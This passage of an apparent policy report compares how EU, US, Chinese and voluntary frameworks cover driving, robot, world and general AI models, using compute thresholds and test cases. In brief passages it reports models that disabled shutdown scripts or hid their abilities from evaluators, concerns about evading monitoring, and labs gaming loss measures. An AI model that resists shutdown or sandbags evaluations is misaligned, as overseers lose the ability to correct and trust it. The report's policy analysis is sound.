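The distillation rule sounds as if it could have reached driving software, but the cost threshold was far too high for that. Suppose an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% utilisation:

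1. Operations per chip-hour: 4 × 10^14 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18.
2. Chip-hours for $5 million: 2.5 million.
3. Operations for $5 million: about 3.6 × 10^24.

Training a 1-billion-parameter student model on 200 billion tokens takes about 10^21 operations, which would cost under $2,000 at these prices. Preparing the teacher's data would cost extra, but the student would still have to be far larger to reach $5 million. The distillation rule would also require the teacher to be a frontier model. The amended definition appears to drop this rule, which makes almost no difference for cars.

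Neither state's definition mentions vehicles or robots. The Assembly analysis lists several exemptions that California's legislators added late, including ones for lawful federal government activity and for risks that would only reduce the value of a company's shares, but none for transport or machinery. A developer whose model meets the definition is still subject to the law if it puts the model in a car.

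California's legislators knew that they were leaving out less advanced models. In its opening findings, *California SB 53* (2025) says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be needed. This is good evidence that legislators set the high threshold deliberately, but it doesn't show that anyone considered robots and decided to exclude them.

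### The test cases under the state laws

The table uses the earlier compute estimates, with a range for Cosmos that allows for either 14 or 36 trillion tokens of base-model training.

| Test case | Broad data | General output | Compute against 10^26 | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Largest model in Waymo's scaling study | Doubtful, since it is all driving | No | 300,000× below | Generality of output, whatever the size |
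| 2. Alpamayo 2 Super | Yes, counting its base | Arguable | 37× below | Compute |
| 3. Cosmos 3 Super | Yes | Probably | 8–11× below | Compute |
| 4. A general model the size of Grok 4 | Yes | Yes | 5× above | Nothing excludes it; revenue sets the duties |

**Case 1, a driving model that outputs only a path or controls,** meets almost none of the conditions. Waymo's research model was trained on 447,000 hours of driving, which is a large data set but perhaps not a broad one. Driving models could grow enough to meet the compute threshold, but the output condition would still exclude this model because its developer designed it to produce one kind of answer to one kind of problem. The revenue test would not exempt Waymo, because its parent company is Alphabet, but that test is irrelevant if the model is already excluded.

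**Case 2, a robot or driving model built on a language model,** is outside both laws for now because it uses too little compute, even though both laws count the compute used to train the language model. IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, says in its summary of New York's definition that the total includes the original training run. California's statute also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

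A robotics company might still have no obligations even if its model crosses the threshold because of the computing power used to train its base model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, license or build applications on other developers' models aren't frontier developers in New York. It is less clear whether fine-tuning a model makes a company a frontier developer, since fine-tuning is a kind of training. California's definition of a frontier developer suggests an answer, because it also depends on how much computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use. Under that definition, a start-up that used 10^23 operations to teach another company's model, trained with 10^26 operations, to move a robot would be a thousand times below the threshold.

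California's rule is more lenient than the EU's. For a base model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the Commission's one-third rule would make the start-up a provider after about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP of further training, while California would require three times as much. No robotics company is known to do robot training on either scale, so the base model's developer is the only one with duties.

Google DeepMind is in a different position because it makes both Gemini and Gemini Robotics, the robot version. If the underlying Gemini model took more than 10^26 operations to train, the robot version did too. Whether the robot version is a frontier model in its own right then depends on whether it is general enough. Its base was designed for general output, but Google DeepMind designed the robot version to produce movement. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York requires a new transparency report when a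 developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and teaching a model to control a humanoid seems substantial. So Google might need to publish a separate report for the robot version, or might have duties only for the original Gemini model.

**Case 3, a world model,** comes closest to qualifying as a frontier model among the systems made for robots and cars. Cosmos 3 Super generates video, sound and movement and can reason in text, so there is a good case that its output is general. Training compute is the only clear obstacle. If the training compute of world models grew 4.5-fold a year, as it has for leading robot models, a successor would pass 10^26 in about a year and a half. A simulator that shows only streets could still fail the output condition, even if its training compute grew just as fast.

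Keeping a world model in-house makes less difference in the United States than in Europe. California's definition depends on who trained the model, and New York's Act covers a model even if the company only develops it in the state. Neither definition requires a sale. Some duties depend on release, however. New York's transparency report, for example, is due when the developer deploys the model. A company with an in-house model above the threshold would therefore be a frontier developer but might not have to publish that report.

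**Case 4, a large general model that can also guide robots,** meets every condition if it was trained with enough compute. The model doesn't need robotics training to be covered, and connecting it to a robot doesn't remove its developer's duties. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is harder to place because Google hasn't disclosed how much compute was used to train Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model behind it. If Flash took less than 10^26 operations, ER 2 is probably outside both laws, even though its training data is broad, its output is general and its developer has ample revenue.

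Compute settles most of these cases today, but it will settle fewer as models grow. The generality of a model's output will matter more, and neither regulators nor courts have yet said what generality means for robots and self-driving cars.

### The three proposals in Congress

Hashim and colleagues compare three frontier AI bills now before Congress. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's definitions would still apply.

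The FRONTIER Act, the oldest, began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026. ArcaMax reports that the draft applied its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue, the same threshold as in California. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would also have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the frontier-oversight portion as a separate bill on 23 July. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support.

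Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte on the original bill's aim, which was to focus on "the largest developers and most advanced models". It would have applied different duties to developers of different sizes. The four cases come out as follows if one takes that description as the test:

- **Case 1:** Waymo's parent is certainly a large developer. The result depends on whether "most advanced" means the most advanced models overall or the most advanced of their kind. The bill's concern with catastrophic risk favours the first meaning, which would leave a driving model out.
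- **Case 2:** A robotics start-up would probably be too small for the main duties. Google wouldn't be, so for Gemini Robotics the question is again how advanced the model is.
- **Case 3:** Nvidia is large enough, and Cosmos 3 Super might or might not be advanced enough. A compute threshold of 10^26 would exclude it, while a test based on capabilities might not.
- **Case 4:** A leading general model from a large developer is exactly what the bill's sponsors described.

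Several of the companies that build robot and driving models are very large, so whether the rules cover those models depends mostly on how the rules define an advanced model, rather than on the developer's size.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before a company could release an advanced model. A robot maker using another company's model would most likely have to wait longer for a new base model. It might also need approval for its own fine-tuned version, depending on how the law treated modifications.

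Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act would probably matter most to robotics, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft has followed. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before internal as well as external deployment, so if a world model or a large teacher model met the definition, the company couldn't avoid testing by keeping it in its own data centre.

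The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a covered general model steered a delivery robot into a pedestrian, the pedestrian might have a claim against the model's developer as well as the robot's manufacturer. A narrow driving model that caused the same injury wouldn't create this liability unless the definition covered it, so the pedestrian's rights could depend on the type of model the robot used.

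Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start around July 2028, a few months after the leading robot models would reach 10^26 FLOP if Epoch AI's trend continues.

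## How Chinese rules sort AI by service and sector

No binding Chinese rule defines a frontier or general-purpose model, either by training compute or by the breadth of its abilities. China has no national AI law yet, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) confirmed in November. It instead has a series of measures for particular technologies and uses, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Most duties begin when a company offers a certain kind of service or sells a certain kind of product.

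### Generating content for the public

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, are China's closest equivalent to a general rule on AI models. They define generative AI technology as models and related technology that can generate "text, images, audios, videos, or other content" (CMS translation). According to the law firm Han Kun (2023), the measures apply to companies that use the technology to provide content to the public in mainland China, and exclude research and internal use. Owning such a model therefore doesn't by itself create any duties under them.

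Some of these companies also have to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Under Article 17 in China Law Translate's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, this applies to services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators have interpreted this category broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. A company that connects its product to a model someone else has already filed can usually register with the local authority through a simpler process.

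The assessment mainly tests what the model writes. Under a technical guideline, TC260-003, the company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and the model should answer 90% of them acceptably. The questions cover subjects such as banned political content, discrimination and trade secrets. A model could pass easily even if it were skilled at hacking or steered a forklift badly.

Companies must also label synthetic content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026) lists the labelling standard, GB 45438-2025, as mandatory since September 2025, and three other generative AI standards as only recommended.

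China's trial measures on science and technology ethics review, which PAI Platform lists as in force, are binding and apply before a product reaches the public. They require outside experts to check the ethics review of certain research, including research on highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that put people's safety or health at risk. A self-driving system under development fits that description well, and a humanoid meant for hospitals might too. The criterion is autonomy in a dangerous setting, so the measures can cover a small driving network without necessarily covering a huge chatbot.

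New law in 2026 hasn't changed the basic approach. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January, mentions AI for the first time, but only in general terms about supporting research and monitoring risks. Luo, a technology lawyer, notes that later guidance may affect how companies must interpret the amendments. Conventus Law also lists new measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services, which simulate a human personality. These could cover a companion robot for the elderly because of how it talks to people.

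### Grading by risk

The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, publishes a framework that grades AI by risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the criteria in the 2025 version: where the AI is used, on what scale, and how intelligent it is. These determine which of five risk levels it falls into, from low to extremely serious. Unlike a compute threshold, the scale criterion can reflect how many robots share a model.

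TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) succeeded that version in September. It keeps the same criteria and gives embodied AI its own list of risks, including deceived or obstructed sensors, physical injury, unhealthy attachment to humanlike robots, and faults that spread through a whole fleet. TC260 lists "hallucinated" decisions by the underlying foundation model among the causes of injury, along with faulty hardware and control software. The committee therefore treats a language model inside a robot as a possible source of physical harm, a risk that the content assessment for chatbots largely omits.

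The framework isn't law. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, calls it guidance that regulators can still use as a standard when they supervise companies (quoted in 陈, 2026, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*). That could matter a good deal because companies in China depend on regulators' goodwill, but a robot maker can't violate the framework the way it can violate a statute.

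TC260 is also drafting a more detailed standard for grading AI applications. According to China Briefing, the July 2026 draft has five levels and five risk domains, including the physical world, and the overall level is the strictest result from any domain, not an average. A warehouse robot with low information risk but major physical risk would therefore rate as major.

### Humanoids have a plan for standards

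In February 2026, a committee under China's industry ministry published a national standard system for humanoids and embodied AI, the country's first according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). More than 120 institutions and companies helped develop it.

China's national standard system for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence is a plan for which standards to write. Huanqiu's *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* describes its six parts, which range from limbs and computing to complete machines and safety, and reports that the committee will now draft industry standards for them. Under China's Standardization Law, only mandatory national standards, marked GB, bind companies by themselves. National standards marked GB/T and all industry standards are only recommended, so a finished industry standard for humanoids would bind a manufacturer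 only if a contract or another rule required it.

Safety standards are still at an early stage. Yin Chengxin, an official in the committee's secretariat, told 杨 (2026) in August that the committee had presented the progress of its research on a safety framework in July. The framework is supposed to cover a robot from development to retirement and make it possible to trace responsibility after an accident.

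The committee has also led work on a tracking platform in Beijing. The Beijing government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) says the platform can give each humanoid a unique identity that it keeps from manufacture to recycling. This would help investigators find every robot with a faulty part, but the platform doesn't set a safety standard that robots must meet.

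Hangzhou, home of the robot maker Unitree, has gone further and passed a local law on embodied AI robotics. The Hangzhou government's *China's first embodied AI robotics regulation takes effect in Hangzhou* (2026) reports that the law took effect on 1 May, after less than a year of drafting. The law is binding within the city, but its main purpose is to help the industry. The Hangzhou government's *China's first local law to boost embodied AI robotics passed in Hangzhou* (2025) says the law supports research, pilot testing and access to data, and is meant to encourage long-term investment.

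Hangzhou's legal definition of an embodied intelligent robot does not separate robots built for specific tasks from general-purpose ones, the distinction that matters most in Europe and the United States. The city government's 2025 draft, *杭州市促进具身智能机器人产业发展条例（草案）*, defined such a robot as a physical agent that perceives, thinks, decides and acts in real surroundings, and can carry out "specific or general" complex tasks. That definition covers both a robot that only sorts parcels and one that can do any household chore. The draft had a chapter on safety management, but four of its seven chapters dealt with infrastructure, innovation, industrial development and applications.

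Other binding safety law in China still covers humanoid robots. The Product Quality Law requires industrial products that could endanger people to meet the relevant safety standards or, if no standard exists, to be safe anyway. This duty applies whatever model the robot uses. But no binding standard specifies how safe a learned movement model has to be or how to test it.

### Cars have mandatory standards

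Driving rules depend on the level of automation. China has its own scale, which *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) describes as broadly parallel to the SAE levels.

For Level 2, where a human supervises, the industry ministry has drafted a mandatory standard, GB 47955-2026, that takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems*, the standard covers systems that work in a single lane, in several lanes or along a navigation route. It sets requirements for their functions, data recording, safety guarantees and user training. The standard applies to ordinary cars, and Gov.cn's *China Issues Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reports that 70% of new passenger cars in China this year have such functions.

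A separate mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, will cover Level 3 and 4 driving systems from 1 July 2027, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). In March, before the standard's final approval, IGARR's *China* (2026) described it as combining conformity tests with an assessment of the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. A safety case suits a neural network because no fixed list of tests can include every situation on the road.

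Companies already need permission to put Level 3 cars on public roads. The industry ministry and three other ministries set up a national pilot scheme in 2023, and the industry ministry granted the first two permits in December 2025. One allowed a Changan car to drive itself in congested traffic in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h. The other allowed an Arcfox car to drive itself on certain Beijing expressways at up to 80 km/h. These conditions limit where and how fast each car may drive itself, but do not limit the size of its model.

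Cities also run their own schemes, including for robotaxis. 厦门市工信局's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）* (2026), draft rules from the city of Xiamen, treats road tests, trials that carry people or goods, and trial commercial service as separate categories. Three city departments share supervision, and the traffic police issue temporary plates for test cars.

The mandatory standards apply to passenger and goods vehicles, so they may not cover a small delivery cart, but local law can. 杭州市人民代表大会常务委员会's *杭州市智能网联车辆测试与应用促进条例* (2024), Hangzhou's regulation on connected vehicles, covers "functional unmanned vehicles" as well as cars. A city with no such regulation could have much less specific rules for the same cart.

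The industry ministry also regulates software updates and advertising. A notice it issued with the market regulator in February 2025 told carmakers to file updates with the authorities before sending them to cars, and not to exaggerate what their systems can do. Updates to functions at Level 3 or above need the ministry's approval. The update rules are important for cars that run on neural networks, because an update can replace the whole driving model overnight without visibly changing the car.

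The ministry took a stricter position on advertising in April 2025, a few weeks after three people died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed. It called carmakers to a meeting and told them to make the limits of their systems clear. Reuters reported from a transcript of the meeting that carmakers could no longer use "autonomous driving" or "smart driving" in advertisements for driver assistance. The ministry's public account warned more generally against exaggerated and false advertising. An instruction at a meeting has less legal force than a mandatory standard, but carmakers need the ministry's approval for every new model, so few would ignore it.

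| Rule | What brings a product under it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Providing generated content to the public | Yes |
| Labelling standard GB 45438-2025 | Synthetic content | Yes |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Use, intelligence and scale | No |
| Application-grading standard | Highest risk across five domains | No, still a draft |
| Humanoid standard system | Being part of the humanoid industry | No |
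| Hangzhou robot regulation | Robotics activity in the city | Yes, but mostly industry support |
| Level 2 standard GB 47955-2026 | Driver assistance in a car, bus or truck | From 1 January 2027 |
| Level 3 and 4 standard GB 44721-2026 | Automated driving in a car, bus or truck | From 1 July 2027 |

### The robot that talks, and the other test cases

Suppose a humanoid robot in a shopping centre answers a customer's question aloud and then fetches a pair of shoes. The generative AI measures apply to the spoken answer because it is generated audio provided to a member of the public, but they probably don't apply to fetching the shoes.

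The measures are hard to read as covering motor commands, although a regulator could try to stretch the phrase "other content" in the definition to include them. The measures require providers to keep illegal material out of their output, label images and video, and handle complaints about content. These duties don't fit motor commands, which have no political content to check.

The split is easy to apply to a robot like those running Gemini Robotics, where one model plans and talks and another moves the arms. It is harder to apply if a single network does both (Case 2). The company would have to register or file the service because the robot talks, and the authorities would test its answers, but the measures would not require them to test how the same network moves the robot. Switching off the robot's voice and screen would probably take it outside the measures without making it any less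 likely to knock someone over.

Cars already show this split. Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, announced in 2024 that MindGPT, the model behind its in-car assistant, had completed the generative AI filing, which concerned the assistant's conversation. A driving model like Alpamayo, which writes a short explanation of each decision, would probably need the same filing only if the car showed those explanations to its passengers, because text that stays inside the computer isn't a service to anyone.

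Whether the measures cover a talking robot depends partly on who it talks to. A factory that builds one for its own workers is using the technology internally, which the measures exclude. It is less clear whether the measures apply when a robot maker sells the robot to the factory, because Ashurst finds that they don't settle whether "the public" includes business customers. JD Supra's *AI Trends For 2026* suggests that foreign companies consider selling only to businesses in China to limit their public-facing duties.

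A driving model that outputs only a path (Case 1) is outside the generative AI measures, as well as the European and American definitions. But from 2027 the car that uses it will have to meet one of two mandatory standards for driving automation, depending on whether a human supervises, so the same network could come under either. The driving network wouldn't need an algorithm filing, but if the car is a robotaxi, the software that assigns passengers to cars might, because China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms cover scheduling and dispatch.

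A world model that generates video (Case 3) clearly counts as generative AI technology. If a carmaker uses the model only to test its own cars, the measures don't apply because the use is internal, however much compute the model took to train. If the carmaker sells access to other carmakers, there is the same uncertainty about business customers, since the measures expressly include services provided through a programming interface. If it lets the public make videos with the model, it clearly has duties. The European rules are stricter about internal use.

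A large general model that can also guide robots (Case 4) comes under the measures once its developer offers it to the public as a chatbot. Neither its size nor its ability to control a robot affects this. A developer whose model had five times California's compute threshold would have no duties under the measures while it kept the model inside the company.

### Fewer unregulated robots, or no check on general ability?

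Arguably, China leaves fewer robots unregulated because it starts from the product and doesn't need to decide whether a model is "general". This view is persuasive for cars. China's new standards address the driving models that frontier definitions leave out, and the Level 2 standard will apply to a type of system that most new Chinese cars already have.

Europe and the United States also regulate cars through vehicle law, so China's advantage, if it has one, is its mandatory standards specifically for driver assistance and automated driving. Those standards don't apply until 2027.

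The argument is much weaker for humanoid robots, which have a sector plan, a tracking platform and a supportive city law, but no mandatory standard of their own. Regulating by sector works only once the sector has rules, and new kinds of machines don't have them at first.

China's binding law largely lacks a check on a model's general capabilities. The generative AI measures don't apply to models in the laboratory, and their assessment is mostly about content. The ethics rules do apply in the laboratory, but they deal with dangerous settings and influence over the public, and don't single out models that could help with a cyberattack.

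Compliance Week makes a good case against taking this too far, arguing that China's filing system already gives the government the control over the release of powerful models that Washington had to improvise with emergency measures in 2026. Beijing could add tests for hacking or for evading human control to a process that companies already go through. Framework 3.0 shows that officials are thinking about such risks. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts or hid their abilities from evaluators, and calls for work on shared principles for catastrophic risks.

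The filing system would still not cover models that companies never offer to the public, including one that a robot maker runs only in its own factories. Developers may not fill this gap voluntarily. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around China's main AI conference, finds that the leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. Such labs have less reason to test for capabilities the law doesn't cover.

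China can be both stricter about a car's driving software and looser about a general model in a laboratory, because it wrote its rules for different problems. The product rules matter more for Case 1, while the lack of a capability check matters more for Case 4.

A national law could add that check. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and on rules for important uses of AI, according to Caixin. Wang didn't say whether the law would single out the most capable models. A draft law by scholars at China University of Political Science and Law would, according to Legal 500, strengthen the governance of advanced AI systems, but it has no legal effect.

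## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

Some developers have promised safety measures that no law required at the time. Such a promise could cover a robot model that falls below every compute threshold. But most makers of robots and self-driving cars haven't signed the main commitments, and the companies that have signed mostly look for dangers unrelated to moving machines.

### The Seoul commitments

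In May 2024, at an online summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

The definition has no compute threshold and includes systems as well as models, so a finished robot could qualify. But it would have to be general and about as capable as the best AI. A driving model that outputs only a path (Case 1) is not general. Alpamayo and most other models in Case 2 are probably not capable enough, since their language models are much smaller than the leading ones. Today's world models (Case 3) are probably not capable enough either, unless "most advanced" means the most advanced of their kind. A leading general model that can also guide robots (Case 4) clearly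 qualifies.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names 13 of the 16 original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere, Mistral AI, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver, Samsung and Zhipu. The other three were Meta, Inflection AI and xAI. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia had also joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

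Each company promised to publish a framework stating which risks it considers intolerable and how it will avoid them. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) quotes the companies' promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases. The commitments don't list the risks, so a company could have chosen to include injuries caused by robots.

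### Which robot and car makers signed

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice helps companies comply with the AI Act's mandatory duties for general-purpose models. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to models with systemic risk.

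The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is shorter and less precise. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

| Maker | Seoul | EU Code | Paris Call | Connection to a signatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No | No | No | Its parent, Alphabet, also owns Google, which signed the first two |
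| Tesla | No | No | No | Elon Musk also runs SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI |
| Wayve | No | No | No | Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in it |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | No | Signed in its own name |
| Figure | No | No | No | Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia have invested in it |
| Physical Intelligence | No | No | No | OpenAI has invested in it |
| Unitree | No | No | No | No signatory is its parent |
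| XPeng | No | No | No | No signatory is its parent |

Nvidia is the only one of the eight companies that signed any voluntary commitments. Waymo comes closest to being covered through a parent company, but Google, which signed, is its sister company, and their parent, Alphabet, did not sign. A company is not bound by commitments made by its investors or by another company with the same chief executive.

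Amazon, which owns the robotaxi company Zoox, is a better example of a parent company that signed. Even if Amazon's promises extend to its subsidiaries, they would not cover a narrow driving model at Zoox, because the Seoul commitments apply only to frontier AI and the EU Code only to general-purpose models. Missing signatures therefore matter less for Case 1 than they seem to. They matter more for Nvidia's world models, because Cosmos 3 Super may be close to the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If it crosses that threshold, Nvidia will have the same legal duties as a signatory but will have to show compliance some other way.

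Hugging Face, which signed the Paris Call, bought the French robot maker Pollen Robotics in 2025. But the Call applies to "frontier models" without defining them, and the signatories probably did not have small robots in mind. They agreed to focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, including loss of control.

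Developers also promised mechanisms to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. A company can shut down a robot planner that runs in its own data centre, but it may be unable to shut down a downloaded model running inside someone else's robot. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the Call too weak. The Call's text supports that criticism, since developers promise to assist independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

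### What company safety frameworks look for

The frameworks that companies published before or after Seoul are more specific. Companies revise them often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Framework | Models covered | Dangers that trigger action |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Its most capable models | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and reasoning that could undermine human control |
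| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | New frontier models, and agents that significantly advance capabilities, even if used only internally | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Its frontier models | CBRN weapons and automated AI research, with cyberattack under watch |
| Nvidia, Frontier AI Risk Assessment (2025) | Frontier models, with risk depending partly on use and autonomy | Cyberattack, CBRN weapons, persuasion, large-scale discrimination |
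| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Its Grok models | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, loss of control |

None of the five treats the ability to move a machine as a danger that by itself triggers action. Nvidia's comes closest, because it considers how a model will be used and how much it does without a human. Those factors could raise a driving model's risk rating, but the listed frontier dangers are still things a person could do with a chatbot.

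OpenAI's definition of severe harm helps to explain the omission. It means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A robot falling on a worker would be far below that threshold, but a bad update to hundreds of thousands of cars or a hacker taking over the fleet could reach it. The frameworks cover the hacking, since a model good enough to break into the cars would trigger the cyberattack category. The model that drives the cars would not trigger any category, although it could cause just as many deaths by malfunctioning.

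The omission is defensible while there are few robots and companies separately test their driving software for crashes. A framework that covered every physical injury would also duplicate a lot of ordinary safety engineering. The omission is harder to defend for a general model that can control many kinds of machine, because its developer may be the only company that knows what the model can do across all of them.

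The EU Code goes slightly further. An appendix to its safety chapter lists the ability to control physical systems among the capabilities developers should consider when identifying systemic risks. This gives signatories with systemic-risk models a reason to ask what happens when someone connects one of those models to a robot, though it doesn't make robot accidents a systemic risk.

### Google DeepMind's robot models

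Google DeepMind has both a frontier framework and a large robotics programme, so its robot models show how a company handles the overlap.

The company describes several layers of protection for Gemini Robotics 1.5. The model should follow the same content rules as other Gemini models when it talks to people, consider whether an action is safe before taking it, and rely on conventional software on the robot to avoid collisions. To test the model's judgement, the team used a benchmark called ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts:

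- Injury scenarios based on hospital records, in which the model has to recognise what could go wrong.
- Videos of accidents about to happen, in which the model has to work out the last moment to intervene.
- Physical limits, such as a maximum load, which the model has to respect when it chooses what to do.

The later test of Gemini Robotics ER 2, which used disguised requests, also concerned unsafe robot behaviour. These tests are sensible for a machine in a kitchen or factory, since they measure whether a model can recognise danger and refuse to cause it. They don't measure physical reliability, so a robot can pass all of them and still drop a pan because its grip slips.

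None of these tests measures the dangers that the Frontier Safety Framework covers. The 2025 technical reports on the robot models don't appear to give separate results for bioweapons, hacking or AI research. Google DeepMind may have relied on tests of the underlying Gemini models, so this doesn't show that it ignored its framework. Robot training is unlikely to make a model better at writing malicious code, so repeating those tests on every robot version would probably add little information.

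Physical skill could still change some of the results. Suppose a language model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus, but a novice would fail at the laboratory work. A robot that could do the work would remove that obstacle, and a test of the language model alone wouldn't detect the change. Robots that move brackets between bins are far from being able to do such work, but the example shows why a company can't always assume that a robot version is no more dangerous than its base model, even for the dangers already in its framework.

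Gemini Robotics ER 2 outputs text, so Google DeepMind could run the framework's existing tests on it with hardly any changes. For an action model that outputs only movements, the company would have to test the base model or design new tests that use a robot.

### Limiting capability by perplexity

A proposal from OpenAI would at least partly replace lists of dangers with a single measure of progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

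Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token, one takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens:

loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p* over all tokens

perplexity = *e*^loss

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options.

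Altman and Brockman want labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had enough safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In a post quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Altman also presented the idea as a way to carry out promises labs had made under a White House accord.

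One argument for perplexity is that it can detect progress that compute thresholds miss. OpenAI published scores for 13 models on held-out data from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as in the formula above, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

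Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, often far less (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)). Some of these models advanced the frontier. A leading general model in Case 4 could therefore be below the compute threshold in California and New York, so those laws are less certain to cover such models than a comparison with Grok 4 suggests.

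### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures on 4 December and welcomed shared measures. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that the measure applies to raw pretrained language models and doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

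*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argues that a lab could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that limiting only pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. That shift could increase risk, because Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

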